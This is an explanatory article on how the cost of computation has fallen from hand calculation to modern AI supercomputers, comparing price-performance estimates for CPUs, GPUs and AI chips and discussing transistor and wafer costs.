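# The falling cost of computing hardware and access to supercomputers

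## What it means for computing to get cheaper

The cost of computing is the price of a given amount of calculation. It has fallen since the first electronic computers of the 1940s, even though the most powerful machines have become more expensive. Computers have also become smaller and less power-hungry, so work that once needed a supercomputer (one of the fastest machines of its day) can later be done on a computer that fits on a desk. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) estimates that Colossus, which the company xAI built for artificial intelligence (AI), contained about $7 billion of hardware in March 2025.

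### Operations and speed

Most scientific and AI software works with floating-point numbers, which, like scientific notation, combine a fixed number of digits with an exponent that places the point. A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one arithmetic step on these numbers, such as an addition or a multiplication. Computing work is measured in FLOP and speed in floating-point operations per second, or FLOP/s, so multiplying speed by time gives work. *FLOP, FLOPs, FLOPS, IsoFLOP* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of accounting, uses the example of NVIDIA's H100, an AI chip. The chip is rated at 989 teraFLOP/s, or 989 trillion operations a second, so it can do at most 3.56 × 10¹⁸ FLOP in an hour. The larger prefixes are peta (10¹⁵) and exa (10¹⁸).

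The number of floating-point operations (FLOP) in a computation depends partly on how they are counted. Chips often multiply two numbers and add a third in a single step. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a methods guide from a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, counts that step as two FLOP, as chip makers usually do. Some measuring software counts it as one, which can halve an estimate. The European Commission's *Article 3*, an online text of the definitions in the EU's AI Act, uses a broader definition that includes any mathematical operation "or assignment" involving floating-point numbers, so storing a value would count too.

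### Number formats

Computers usually represent each number with 64, 32, 16, 8 or 4 bits. Using fewer bits makes calculations less accurate but allows more operations per second. Pilz and colleagues compare the choice to writing a sum of money as "$15,228,349,053.84" or as "$15 billion". AI training mostly used 32-bit numbers until the 2010s, moved to 16 bits late in that decade and now seems to be moving to 8.

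A chip's rated speed depends heavily on the number of bits used for each number. For the H100, NVIDIA lists 67 teraFLOP/s at 32 bits, 1,979 at 16 bits and 3,958 at 8 bits. The 16-bit and 8-bit figures assume "sparsity", meaning that many of the numbers are zeros, which the chip can skip. Without that assumption, both figures halve, which is where the 989 comes from. For the GB300 NVL72, a newer cabinet of 72 chips, NVIDIA lists 100 teraFLOP/s at 64 bits and 1,080 petaFLOP/s at 4 bits, a difference of more than ten thousand times.

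Whole supercomputers can change rank in this way. Microsoft's Eagle and Japan's Fugaku are close on LINPACK, the traditional 64-bit test of supercomputers, at 5.6 × 10¹⁷ and 4.4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. But Fugaku has no chips specialised for low-precision arithmetic, and Pilz and colleagues put Eagle almost seven times ahead at 8 bits.

### Processors, memory and AI supercomputers

The central processing unit (CPU) is the general-purpose processor found in every computer, good at long chains of varied instructions. A graphics processing unit (GPU) does many calculations in parallel. Engineers designed GPUs to draw images, but the chips also suit neural networks, which consist largely of simple arithmetic repeated on a huge scale. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* describes GPUs as the primary hardware for training AI. The two kinds of processor work together, and the GB300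 cabinet has 36 CPUs alongside its 72 GPUs.

A fast GPU is of little use if data reaches it slowly. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is made of stacked memory chips placed beside the processor and linked to it by a very wide connection. The H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory and can move 3.35 terabytes a second. The Rubin GPU, two generations later, has eight stacks that hold 288 gigabytes and deliver 22 terabytes a second, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia launches Vera Rubin NVL72 AI supercomputer at CES*.

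That headline applies the term "AI supercomputer" to a single cabinet. Pilz and colleagues use it more strictly, for a system on one campus that can support training large AI models and that has, when it begins operating, at least 1% of the speed of the leading system. In March 2025 the leading system, Colossus, ran at about 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s (16-bit), so the threshold was about 2 × 10¹⁸. A Rubin cabinet, at the 288 petaFLOP/s that NVIDIA lists for 16-bit work, would reach about a seventh of that. The threshold rises as the leading system gets faster, so a new machine may be too slow to qualify even if its speed would have been enough a few years earlier.

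### Moore's law

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors (tiny switches) on a chip doubles about every two years. In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, Moore (1965) looked at the number of components per circuit that minimized the cost of each component. That number had been doubling every year, and he expected it to reach 65,000 by 1975. According to *1965*, the Computer History Museum's short history of the law, he slowed the forecast in 1975 to a doubling every two years, and Carver Mead coined the name "Moore's law".

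Moore's law is about how many components fit on a chip, though people often quote it as if it were about price. Moore made a separate forecast for cost: by 1970, making a component would cost a tenth of what it did in 1965. Over the same five years, he expected the most economical circuit to grow from 50 components to about 1,000. Together, these forecasts imply that the circuit would cost twice as much, because it would have twenty times the components at a tenth of the cost each. How much calculation a buyer gets for the money also depends on what designers do with the extra transistors.

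### Four prices

"The cost of computing" can mean any of four prices. The simplest is the purchase price of a chip. Epoch AI estimates that an H100, on its card or module but without a server, cost $30,000 in 2023, $28,000 in 2024 and $26,000 in 2025. Dividing a chip's speed by its purchase price gives its price-performance, in FLOP/s per dollar. Comparisons between makers can mislead because the prices are not measured the same way. Google and Amazon have designed chips mainly for their own data centres, so Epoch AI uses what they pay their manufacturing partners. This makes their chips look cheaper relative to NVIDIA's, whose price includes NVIDIA's profit.

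Many users rent chips instead of buying them, usually by the GPU-hour, which is the use of one GPU for one hour. The rent has to cover a share of the cost of the server, building and electricity, plus the owner's profit. It also changes with demand from week to week, so it can rise while chips get cheaper.

Owning a whole system costs far more than buying its chips. Pilz and colleagues multiply the chip bill by 1.64 to cover complete servers and by another 1.23 for the network, then take off 15% for bulk discounts. A thousand H100s cost $26 million at the 2025 price, so the working hardware would cost about $45 million. Pilz and colleagues also cite an estimate of $11.7 million per megawatt for the data centre itself. With their allowances for cooling and other equipment, a thousand H100s would need roughly 1.6 megawatts, which adds another $18 million. The total is about $63 million excluding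 electricity, or 2.4 times the price of the chips. These numbers are rough. The server factor comes from three older NVIDIA chips, and Pilz and colleagues expect the true hardware cost to lie within a factor of three of their estimates.

The fourth price is that of completing a fixed computation, and for someone with a particular job to do it is the one that matters. For rented chips:

cost = FLOP needed ÷ (peak FLOP/s × utilisation × 3,600) × price per GPU-hour

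Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that a real task achieves, and 3,600 is the number of seconds in an hour, so the bracket gives the useful work from one GPU-hour. Suppose a job needs 10²¹ FLOP, and a GPU with a peak of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s rents for $2 an hour and runs at 40% utilisation. One GPU-hour yields 1.44 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, so the job takes about 694 GPU-hours and costs about $1,390.

The number of chips does not affect the cost in this formula, as long as utilisation stays at 40%. One GPU would finish the example job in 29 days and a hundred would finish it in seven hours, for the same money. The formula leaves out a developer's spending on salaries and data. It also usually misses earlier experiments and failed runs, because published figures for training compute, the total FLOP used to train an AI model, normally cover only the final version.

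### Inflation, achieved speed and format

The same hardware can show quite different trends depending on how the analyst measures it. Inflation is the mildest complication. Epoch AI finds that the performance a dollar buys in AI chips has recently grown by 49% a year with inflation adjustment and 45% without it. Over ten years, those rates would compound to gains of 54-fold and 41-fold. Analysts don't agree on how to adjust for inflation. Our World in Data uses US consumer prices because it lacks an index specific to AI, and acknowledges that the result reflects what else the money could have bought. Pilz and colleagues use a producer price index for data processing and hosting.

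Achieved speed matters more than peak speed. Epoch AI estimates that large training runs typically reach 30–50% of peak. Its *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* attributes the shortfall to processors sitting idle while data arrives from memory or other chips, and to work that does not divide neatly into parallel parts. It cites 25% for OpenAI's language model GPT-3 and 56.5% for Google's LaMDA. On identical chips rented at the same price, the higher rate would complete more than twice as much work per dollar, a difference that a list of peak speeds and prices does not show.

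Buyers who need 64-bit arithmetic and buyers who can use 16 bits may see very different trends. NVIDIA lists 64-bit speeds of 34 teraFLOP/s for the H100 (excluding its specialized matrix units) and 33 for the much newer Rubin, while the 16-bit speed rises about fourfold. Analysts handle number formats differently, so their growth rates are not interchangeable. Our World in Data charts 32-bit speed, and Pilz and colleagues chart 16-bit speed. Epoch AI multiplies operations per second by the number of bits in each, so that doubling a chip's speed by halving the bits does not count as an improvement.

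### Converting growth rates

Some sources give growth per year and others give a doubling time. A quantity that doubles every T years grows by a factor of 2^(1/T) each year, and it takes 3.32 × T years to grow tenfold, because 2^3.32 is about 10. For example, a quantity that doubles every two years grows by about 41% a year (2^(1/2) ≈ 1.41) and takes about 6.6 years to grow tenfold.

The price of computing falls by a smaller percentage than the amount a dollar buys rises. When a dollar buys 41% more computing, the same computation costs 1/1.41, or 71%, of what it did, a drop of 29%.

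| Doubling time of price-performance | Growth per year | Fall in price of a fixed computation per year | Years to a tenfold gain | Years to a thousandfold gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 100% | 50% | 3.3 | 10 |
| 1.5 years | 59% | 37% | 5.0 | 15 |
| 2 years | 41% | 29% | 6.6 | 20 |
| 2.5 years | 32% | 24% | 8.3 | 25 |
| 4 years | 19% | 16% | 13.3 | 40 |

Small differences in doubling time make a large difference to how long big gains take. Epoch AI's estimate of 49% improvement a year corresponds to a doubling every 1.7 years, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.4 to 2.3 years. A thousandfold gain would take 14 years at the short end of that range and 23 at the long end.

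### Three quantities to keep apart

Of the various prices of computing, the price of a fixed amount falls most dependably over long periods. For example, Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP to train its image model ImageGPT in 2020. The estimate is based on a reported 2,500 days on one V100, an older NVIDIA chip, at an assumed 30% utilisation. A newer H100 at the same utilisation would do the same calculation in about 316 days, or about an eighth of the chip time.

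The price of the largest supercomputer depends on how much computing power its owner chooses to buy, as well as on technology. Pilz and colleagues find that the speed of the leading AI supercomputers grew 2.5-fold a year between 2019 and 2025, while their hardware cost grew 1.9-fold a year. Each unit of speed became cheaper, but total cost rose because owners bought so many more units.

The price of a given AI capability, such as translating at a certain standard, depends on both hardware and methods. Better methods reach the same result with fewer operations, a gain known as algorithmic efficiency, and Our World in Data notes that such advances often bring large speedups. The two effects multiply. If the price of a FLOP halves while researchers cut the number of FLOP needed to a third, the capability costs a sixth of what it did. A law that takes effect at a fixed amount of training compute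 (a compute threshold) doesn't account for better methods, so the capability of models just below the threshold can rise from year to year.

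## How fast the price of a calculation has fallen

Since the 1940s, the amount of computing a dollar buys has usually doubled every one to four years. The pace has varied widely between decades and kinds of chip. Published estimates also differ because researchers have measured different machines at different prices.

### From hand calculation to 2006

The longest record of computing prices starts with clerks doing sums on paper. *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (Nordhaus, 2007) gives prices and speeds for 253 devices, from nineteenth-century calculators to the personal computers of 2006. Its unit of speed is that of a person who, working by hand, can add two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiply them in 80.

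The machines did very different jobs, so Nordhaus used several measures and joined them into a chain. Until the Second World War almost every commercial machine could only add, and he compared addition times. For machines that could do more, one of his measures was a formula by the roboticist Hans Moravec:

computing power = (6 + log₂ of memory + half the word length) ÷ average time per operation

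The word length is the number of bits in each number. The average time assumes seven additions for every multiplication. For a person working at the speeds above, this average is about 16 seconds. For recent computers, Nordhaus used benchmarks, which are standard sets of programs that testers run and time. The SPEC2000 benchmark, for example, included programs for chess, data compression and face recognition.

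Errors could accumulate in an index that links a long chain of measures, so Nordhaus checked his index against a direct test. A Dell computer took 60 seconds to do 100 billion multiplications and 315 seconds to do a trillion additions. Moravec's formula puts that at 470 billion times the speed of hand calculation. The chained index gave 410 billion for the same computer, which is very close for a comparison of this size.

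He first worked out what an hour's use of each machine costs its owner. He assumed interest of 10% a year above inflation, depreciation of 10% a year and 2,000 hours of use a year, and added running costs. A $2,000 computer would then cost about $400 a year, or 20 cents an hour, before running costs. He divided the hourly cost by the machine's hourly output to get the price of a calculation. The assumptions are crude, but an error of 10 or 20% hardly matters when the price has changed by a factor of trillions.

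Nordhaus concludes that computing has improved by a factor of between 1.7 trillion and 76 trillion since hand calculation, depending on the measure. In his detailed results for 1850 to 2006, speed rose 2.05 trillion-fold and the price of a calculation, after inflation, fell 7.1 trillion-fold. The price fell 73 trillion-fold relative to wages, because wages rose about tenfold after inflation.

Almost all of the fall in price happened after 1945. Before then, his fitted trend is a fall of 0.6% a year, which is too small to distinguish from no change. Mechanical calculators did help. In a 1909 comparison by the manufacturer Burroughs, a clerk with an adding machine worked six times as fast as one without. But the advantage over older methods was still modest decades later. At a contest in Tokyo in 1946, a champion abacus user beat the US Army's most expert calculator operator in Japan in four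 rounds out of five.

A break in the trend at 1944 fits the data best, though nearby years fit about as well. Electronic machines were beginning to replace mechanical ones at that time. The pre-war figures are rough, and estimates for early machines can differ threefold. Errors that large could change the slow pre-war trend but could not create the break. The typical price of computing in Nordhaus's data fell about 760-fold between the 1940s and the 1960s.

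Nordhaus gives his growth rates in logarithmic form. In ordinary percentages, the price of a calculation fell about 36% a year from 1945 to 1955, and between 30 and 35% a year over the next two decades. The decline slowed to 19% a year between 1975 and 1985, then sped up to 52% between 1985 and 1995 and eased to 46% from 1995 to 2006. Over the whole post-war period, a dollar bought about 57% more computing each year, so the amount it bought doubled about every year and a half. Prices had already been falling for twenty years when Moore published his article in 1965. Nordhaus could not explain why the decline slowed in the 1960s and 1970s.

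In the 1990s and early 2000s, the US government's price index for personal computers fell roughly half as fast as Nordhaus's price of computing power. The official index adjusts computer prices for features such as memory and disk size, whereas Nordhaus measured the cost of completing set tasks. Buyers also pay for much besides calculation. In late 2005, an Intel Pentium 4 processor cost $218, and the Dell computer that contained it cost $809. The other $591 went on the disk, ports, software, case and assembly, whose prices probably do not fall as quickly.

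A later review found a similar speed-up towards the end of the century. *Trends in the cost of computing* (2015), by AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, compared four attempts to measure the long-run trend. It concluded that computing per dollar had grown tenfold about every four years over the previous quarter century, or doubled every 1.2 years. Growth since the 1940s was slower overall, with instructions per second per dollar growing tenfold roughly every five years and FLOP/s per dollar every 7.7 years.

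The four attempts are not four independent confirmations. Two of them, including an early version of Nordhaus's work, relied largely on data that Moravec had collected. A third was a Wikipedia table that AI Impacts called dubious, because it had few citations and its 2015 price could not be confirmed after half an hour of trying. The best support for the four-year figure is its agreement with Nordhaus's rates for the years after 1985.

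### Ordinary processors since 2000

The fast pace of the 1990s did not last for CPUs. *Twenty-first century progress in computing* (Coyle and Hampton, 2023) extended Nordhaus's work by matching later SPEC benchmark scores with processor prices for chips from 2000 to 2022.

SPEC publishes one score for how quickly a computer finishes a single task and another for how many tasks it finishes in a given time. The second score measures the combined work of all the processors (cores) in a modern chip, which run side by side. SPEC also tests integer (whole-number) arithmetic separately from floating-point arithmetic.

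Coyle and Hampton state their results as base-10 logarithmic rates, which look much smaller than ordinary percentages. Their average of 19.5% for 2000 to 2005, for instance, means the price of a calculation fell by 36% a year. The table converts all their rates to ordinary percentages.

| Yearly fall in the price of CPU computing | 2000–2005 | 2005–2015 | 2015–2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integer, many tasks | 44% | 22% | 11% |
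| Integer, single task | 22% | 13% | 5% |
| Floating-point, many tasks | 45% | 21% | 9% |
| Floating-point, single task | 30% | 17% | 15% rise |
| Average of the four | 36% | 19% | 3% |

The average price fall after 2015 was only 3% a year largely because of one test, in which the price of floating-point speed on a single task rose by 15% a year. Coyle and Hampton link this rise to slower technical progress and perhaps to strong demand from AI and other heavy users. Pandemic chip shortages may also have contributed. Prices in the other three tests fell by an average of nearly 9% a year. That is still less than half the pace of the early 2000s on any comparison, and the 5% fall for single integer tasks is too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

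In their summary they date the slowdown to the mid-2010s, but their own rates had already dropped by about half after 2005. They chose the two break years in advance, picking 2005 because shrinking transistors had just stopped bringing matching savings in power, and 2015 because it divided the period fairly evenly. The results therefore show that progress slowed, but not exactly when.

The price of a calculation fell about a hundredfold over the 22 years. It fell nearly a thousandfold for buyers with many tasks to run at once, but the price of speed on a single task fell only a little more than tenfold. These results apply mainly to servers, because SPEC's tests cover few personal computers or phones.

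Many buyers have also moved some of their work from CPUs to GPUs, so the price of a CPU calculation no longer reflects what they pay. Coyle and Hampton combined the two kinds of chip in a single index. They had no figures for how much computing people do on each, so they tried several assumptions. The combined price fell about 4% a year after 2015 if GPUs made up only 5% of the mix by 2022, and about 17% a year if they made up half. When Coyle and Hampton weighted the chips by their share of the computing in the world's 500 fastest supercomputers, it fell 13% a year.

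They also tracked what Amazon charged British customers to rent computers by the hour. Adjusted for performance and inflation, these prices fell fastest around late 2013, when a new competitor entered the market, and have fallen more slowly since the mid-2010s.

### Graphics chips

GPUs have improved faster than CPUs, but estimates of how much faster vary. AI Impacts (2017) checked whether performance per dollar in recent hardware was still growing at the old rate of tenfold every four years, and found much slower growth. It used archived pages of Passmark, a website that collects benchmark scores and prices and ranks chips by value for money. The scores at the top of the ranking fluctuated, probably because of errors, so AI Impacts tracked the 95th percentile of the top 50 GPUs. Performance per dollar at that percentile doubled every 3.7 years, or grew tenfold in about 12 years.

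Peak 32-bit speeds and launch prices from Wikipedia gave a similar result, with speed per dollar rising tenfold every 10 to 16 years. AI Impacts saw no sign that progress was slowing between 2011 and 2017, so the lower rate seems to describe that whole period. It acknowledged that many chips had no clear release price and that its researchers found mistakes mostly by noticing implausible results. Mistakes that gave plausible results were therefore more likely to remain.

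In 2022, Epoch AI found a shorter doubling time using a much larger dataset. It combined two datasets into one covering 470 GPUs from NVIDIA, AMD and Intel, released between 2006 and 2021. It left out earlier chips because their speeds were hard to verify and they could not do general-purpose computing in the same way. Across the whole set, 32-bit FLOP/s per dollar doubled every 2.46 years, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.24 to 2.72 years.

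Epoch AI then looked at GPUs used to train AI models. It identified 42 of them in 75 papers on milestone models, and 26 of these were in its dataset. The price-performance of those 26 doubled every 2.07 years, faster than in the full set. With so few chips, the interval runs from 1.54 to 3.13 years, and the difference is not statistically significant. The faster rate may also reflect laboratories moving from mid-range chips to top ones, which would make the trend rise faster than the technology improved. For this reason Epoch AI preferred a figure of about 2.5 years.

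Among the GPUs that offered the best value in each month, performance per dollar grew more slowly, doubling every 2.95 years. This explains part of the gap with AI Impacts, which also looked at the best-value chips. Its range of 10 to 16 years for a tenfold gain corresponds to a doubling every 3.0 to 4.8 years. The low end matches Epoch AI's result.

Coyle and Hampton analysed the same 470 GPUs using separate growth rates before and after 2015, rather than a single rate, and found that growth in performance per dollar slowed from 39% to 21% a year. At the later rate, performance per dollar doubles every 3.7 years.

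The latest study of NVIDIA's data-centre chips is more favourable. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) covers 102 GPUs from the mid-2000s to 2025. Peak 16-bit speed grew 62% a year, doubling every 1.43 years. Launch prices also rose 15% a year, doubling every 5.03 years, so performance per dollar grew much more slowly than speed. It rose about 41% a year at 16 bits (doubling every 2.0 years) and 31% a year at 32 bits (doubling every 2.5 years).

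The 32-bit result is close to Epoch AI's 2.46 years, even though the chips selected are very different. Data-centre GPUs gained speed faster than the wider range of GPUs, but their prices also rose faster.

Part of the 16-bit trend is a one-time gain from moving to shorter numbers. NVIDIA's chips had no hardware for 16-bit arithmetic before 2016, so Del Sozzo and colleagues used 32-bit speeds for the earlier ones. The trend also includes the gain from the specialised matrix units that NVIDIA added in 2017. Both gains are real savings for anyone whose software can use them. If the software can also skip zeros, the growth in 16-bit performance per dollar rises to 50% a year.

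Prices are the weakest part of the study by Del Sozzo and colleagues. They found launch prices for only 68 of the 102 GPUs. NVIDIA often announces no official price for its most powerful chips, and large customers negotiate discounts. The prices are also not adjusted for inflation. Adjusting them would make the gains per dollar slightly larger.

### What AI chip buyers get for their money

Epoch AI estimated in 2026 that performance per dollar had recently grown by 49% a year. For each quarter from 2023 to 2025, it added up the performance of all the chips sold, across 24 models, and divided the total by the amount buyers spent on them. This gives the performance that an average dollar bought, so models that sold more count for more. Studies of chip models usually give each model equal weight, even if one sold a thousand units and another a million.

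Performance per dollar rose only 6% a year from early 2023 to mid-2024, while NVIDIA's H100 and the closely related H200 accounted for most of the spending. It then roughly doubled each year as buyers switched to Blackwell, NVIDIA's next generation. In late 2025 the GB200, a Blackwell chip, offered 1.8 times as much performance per dollar as the H100, and the newer GB300 offered 2.3 times as much. Together, the GB200 and GB300 accounted for 20% of spending in the last quarter of 2024 and 79% a year later.

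Three years with a single change of generation are weak evidence for a long-term rate. Data ending in mid-2024 would have shown almost no progress, while data starting then would have shown a doubling every year. A longer comparison gives the average some support. According to Epoch AI, the GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as NVIDIA's P100 did at its launch in 2016, after inflation, and delivers about 200 times the performance. It is therefore 37 times as cost-effective after nine years, which is also an improvement of about 49% a year. This compares only two chips, though, and other choices would give other rates.

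In these figures, Google's TPU v6e had 5.9 times the performance per dollar of NVIDIA's H100 in late 2025, and Amazon's Trainium2 had 4.4 times. These ratios overstate the advantage of Google's and Amazon's chips, because Epoch AI prices them near procurement cost but prices NVIDIA's chips at what customers pay. An outside buyer could not have bought Google's chips for near that cost, and customers who rent them also pay Google's margin.

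This affects the comparison between companies much more than the growth rate. Epoch AI's quarterly figures imply that average performance per dollar rose 2.5-fold for all chips together between the first quarter of 2023 and the last quarter of 2025, and 2.8-fold for NVIDIA's A100, H100, H200, GB200 and GB300 alone. The growth would therefore have been at least as fast without Google and Amazon.

The computing performance a dollar buys also depends on where the buyer is, because the United States restricts exports of advanced chips. NVIDIA designed its H20 to stay within limits on sales to China. Del Sozzo and colleagues calculate that NVIDIA's B300 offers 5.2 times as much performance per dollar as the H20. When the US government agreed in December 2025 to allow exports of the H200, the gap between the B300 and the best chip available to buyers in China fell to 2.6 times.

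### Why the estimates differ

The table puts the main estimates side by side, with every rate converted to yearly growth in performance per dollar.

| Source | Hardware and period | Measure of speed | Price | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nordhaus | Calculators and computers, 1945–2006 | Chain of several measures | Cost of owning and running the machine | 57% | 1.5 years |
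| AI Impacts | Computers, about 1990–2015 | Instructions or FLOP per second | Varies by dataset | 78% | 1.2 years |
| Coyle and Hampton | CPUs, 2000–2005 | SPEC benchmarks | Chip price around release | 57% | 1.5 years |
| Coyle and Hampton | CPUs, 2005–2015 | SPEC benchmarks | Chip price around release | 23% | 3.4 years |
| Coyle and Hampton | CPUs, 2015–2022 | SPEC benchmarks | Chip price around release | 3% | 21 years |
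| AI Impacts | Best-value GPUs, 2011–2017 | Passmark benchmark | Market price at the time | 21% | 3.7 years |
| Epoch AI | 470 GPUs, 2006–2021 | Peak 32-bit | Published price | 33% | 2.5 years |
| Epoch AI | 26 of these GPUs used for AI | Peak 32-bit | Published price | 40% | 2.1 years |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues | NVIDIA data-centre GPUs, 2007–2025 | Peak 32-bit | Launch price, not adjusted for inflation | 31% | 2.5 years |
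| Del Sozzo and colleagues | NVIDIA data-centre GPUs, 2007–2025 | Peak 16-bit | Launch price, not adjusted for inflation | 41% | 2.0 years |
| Epoch AI | AI chips sold, 2023–2025 | Peak speed × bits per number | Purchase price or procurement cost, weighted by spending | 49% | 1.7 years |

How fast the price has fallen depends most on the kind of chip. Between 2015 and 2022, performance per dollar grew about 3% a year for CPUs and 21% a year for GPUs. Over ten years, those rates would multiply performance per dollar by about 1.4 for CPUs and nearly seven for GPUs. A company whose software runs only on CPUs would have benefited little from the progress in GPUs.

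Estimates of how fast price-performance grows can vary with the number format, even when they come from the same researcher. Epoch AI cites 2019 estimates by Bergal in which GPU price-performance doubled every 4.4 years for 32-bit operations, every 3.0 years for 16-bit operations, and every 1.8 years for 16-bit operations that combine a multiplication and an addition. Epoch AI suspects that these estimates relied on too few chips (nine, by its account), but the studies in the table also show faster growth for shorter numbers. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that 64-bit performance per dollar grew only 5% a year among the data-centre GPUs with few 64-bit units.

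The most dramatic claims compare chips running at different number formats. In 2024 Jensen Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive, presented a thousandfold gain in AI computing over eight years. Del Sozzo and colleagues point out that he compared a chip that did 19 trillion operations a second at 16 bits with one that did 20,000 trillion at 4 bits with the help of sparsity. The fastest chip in their dataset reaches 2,250 trillion at 16 bits without sparsity, about 120 times the speed of the first chip. That is still very fast progress, but most of the advertised gain disappears when the format stays the same. Both figures measure only speed and don't account for the higher price of newer chips.

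The estimates also depend on which prices are used. Launch prices are easy to compare but may not be what anyone paid. Passmark's market prices include old chips that have become cheap, and Epoch AI's purchase prices are estimates from reported deals and company statements. Nordhaus used the prices of whole computers, which include parts that do little calculation. He calculated that if calculation made up all of a computer's value in 1965 but only a quarter in 2005, leaving out the other parts would raise the yearly gain from about 57% to 62%.

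Performance per dollar does not always grow fastest for the best chips. The launch price of each year's most powerful NVIDIA GPU rose 23% a year, ranging from $1,300 to $55,000, and performance per dollar for these GPUs grew 2 to 3 percentage points more slowly than for the full range. The performance that the average dollar buys can grow at a different rate, because it also rises when buyers switch to better chips that are already on sale.

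Most of the recent studies measure peak speed, but memory bandwidth, the rate at which memory can deliver data, has improved much more slowly. Del Sozzo and colleagues find that memory bandwidth per dollar grew only about 8% a year, doubling every nine years, and memory capacity per dollar grew 9%. The cost of jobs that depend mainly on moving data has therefore fallen far more slowly than the cost per FLOP/s. For jobs limited by arithmetic, such as much of AI training, the 16-bit rates are a better guide, provided utilisation does not fall as chips get faster.

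## What makes a calculation cheaper

Chips do arithmetic with transistors, so the amount of computing a dollar buys depends on how many transistors it buys and how much work each of them does:

performance per dollar = transistors per dollar × performance per transistor

Better manufacturing raises the first factor by fitting more transistors onto the same area of silicon. For decades it also raised the second, because smaller transistors switched faster. Those speed gains stopped around 2004, and designers have since looked for other ways to get more work out of each transistor.

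### Smaller transistors

Manufacturers build chips on thin discs of silicon called wafers and then cut the wafers up. The cost of a transistor is:

cost per transistor = wafer cost ÷ (good chips per wafer × transistors per chip)

Suppose a $10,000 wafer produces 500 working chips with a billion transistors each. A billion transistors then cost $20. If the next generation fits twice as many transistors on each chip and nothing else changes, a billion transistors cost $10. If the wafer also doubles in price, they still cost $20.

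Engineers call each generation of manufacturing technology a node and label it with a length, such as 28 nanometres. Flamm (2021), in *Measuring Moore’s Law*, explains that a new node traditionally made the smallest features 30% shorter. Since 0.7 × 0.7 is 0.49, each transistor took up about half the area. The cost of processing a given area of silicon barely changed over long periods, so the cost of a transistor roughly halved with each node. New nodes arrived about every three years until the mid-1990s, which implies that the cost of a transistor fell by 21% a year, and every two years after that, which implies a fall of almost 30% a year.

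Processing costs stayed nearly flat partly because manufacturers kept moving to larger wafers. Many steps treat a whole wafer at once, so a larger one yields more chips for little extra work. The last move, to 300-millimetre wafers, came around 2002. Intel expected 450-millimetre wafers at its 22-nanometre node in 2012, but the industry had not introduced them by 2020.

In 2015 Intel published figures for its own costs, relative to its 130-nanometre node. Flamm read these values off Intel's chart:

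| Year | Node (nanometres) | Processing cost per area | Area per transistor | Cost per transistor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | 130 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2006 | 65 | 1.24 | 0.38 | 0.47 |
| 2010 | 32 | 1.64 | 0.15 | 0.24 |
| 2012 | 22 | 1.93 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| 2014 | 14 | 2.49 | 0.04 | 0.11 |

Processing became two and a half times as expensive, but transistors shrank so much that the cost per transistor still fell by almost 90%. It fell by 14 to 18% a year until 2012 and by 22% a year at the last node. Flamm doubts that all these figures are measured averages, because the area per transistor falls by exactly 38% at five nodes in a row. Even if the figures are right, costs mostly fell more slowly than expected from the older pattern.

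### The dispute over 28 nanometres

Other companies reported that transistors had stopped getting cheaper altogether. Zvi Or-Bach, head of a company that develops three-dimensional chips, argued in 2014 that cost per transistor had stopped falling at the 28-nanometre node. He writes that Milind Shah of Google confirmed this in 2023 at IEDM, an industry conference. Tom's Hardware's *Chips aren't getting cheaper to make* reproduces Shah's chart, in which the cost of 100 million transistors is flat or rising after 28 nanometres. PC Gamer's *Google says per-transistor chip costs stopped getting cheaper 10 years ago* questions the claim, noting that it would mean transistors at 5 and 3 nanometres cost slightly more than those at 28.

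Or-Bach has a commercial interest in alternatives to shrinking transistors, but Flamm records similar public complaints from NVIDIA, AMD, Qualcomm and Broadcom, which design chips and pay others to make them. NVIDIA and AMD skipped the 20-nanometre generation for their graphics chips and went without a new node from 2011 to 2016. A marketing director at Samsung, which makes chips for other companies, said that cost per transistor had risen at 14 nanometres, whereas Intel's figures show its own cost per transistor falling fastest at that node.

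The two sides disagree partly because they count different costs. A manufacturer's processing cost excludes the cost of designing the chip and the cost of the masks, the patterned plates used to print it onto silicon. Flamm cites an estimate that designing an advanced chip cost under $30 million in 2004, $170 million in 2010 and $270 million in 2014. A $270 million design adds $2,700 to the cost of each chip if the company makes 100,000 of them, but only $27 if it makes 10 million. A new node can therefore lower the cost per chip for a company with huge sales and raise it for a smaller one.

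How much a chip shrinks also depends on what its transistors do. According to Or-Bach, the cells of SRAM, the fast memory built into processors, stopped shrinking at the 5-nanometre generation. If SRAM fills half of a chip and the other half shrinks by 50%, the whole chip shrinks by only 25%.

Market prices give some independent evidence. Flamm cites a quality-adjusted index of the prices chip designers paid for finished wafers, which fell 16% in 2005 but only 8% in 2010. The US government's index of microprocessor prices fell about 50% a year in the late 1990s and 3% a year from late 2011 to early 2015. Another study found no slowdown in the decline of quality-adjusted prices for Intel's processors, but Flamm argues that it left out chip characteristics that affect cost. Prices are also an imperfect guide to costs because profit margins change.

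The latest wafer prices come mostly from unconfirmed press reports, because TSMC, the largest contract chipmaker, does not comment on pricing. HWCooling's *TSMC’s 1.6nm chips will be unprecedentedly expensive* puts the price of a wafer at under $5,000 ten years ago, $18,000 to $20,000 at 3 nanometres and about $30,000 at 2 nanometres. A 1.6-nanometre wafer might cost up to $45,000. Factories and equipment have also become much more expensive. *HPC Forecast*, in *Communications of the ACM*, puts the cost of a leading factory at nearly $10 billion. Tom's Hardware puts it at $20 billion to $30 billion, and says a single advanced machine for printing circuits costs about $200 million.

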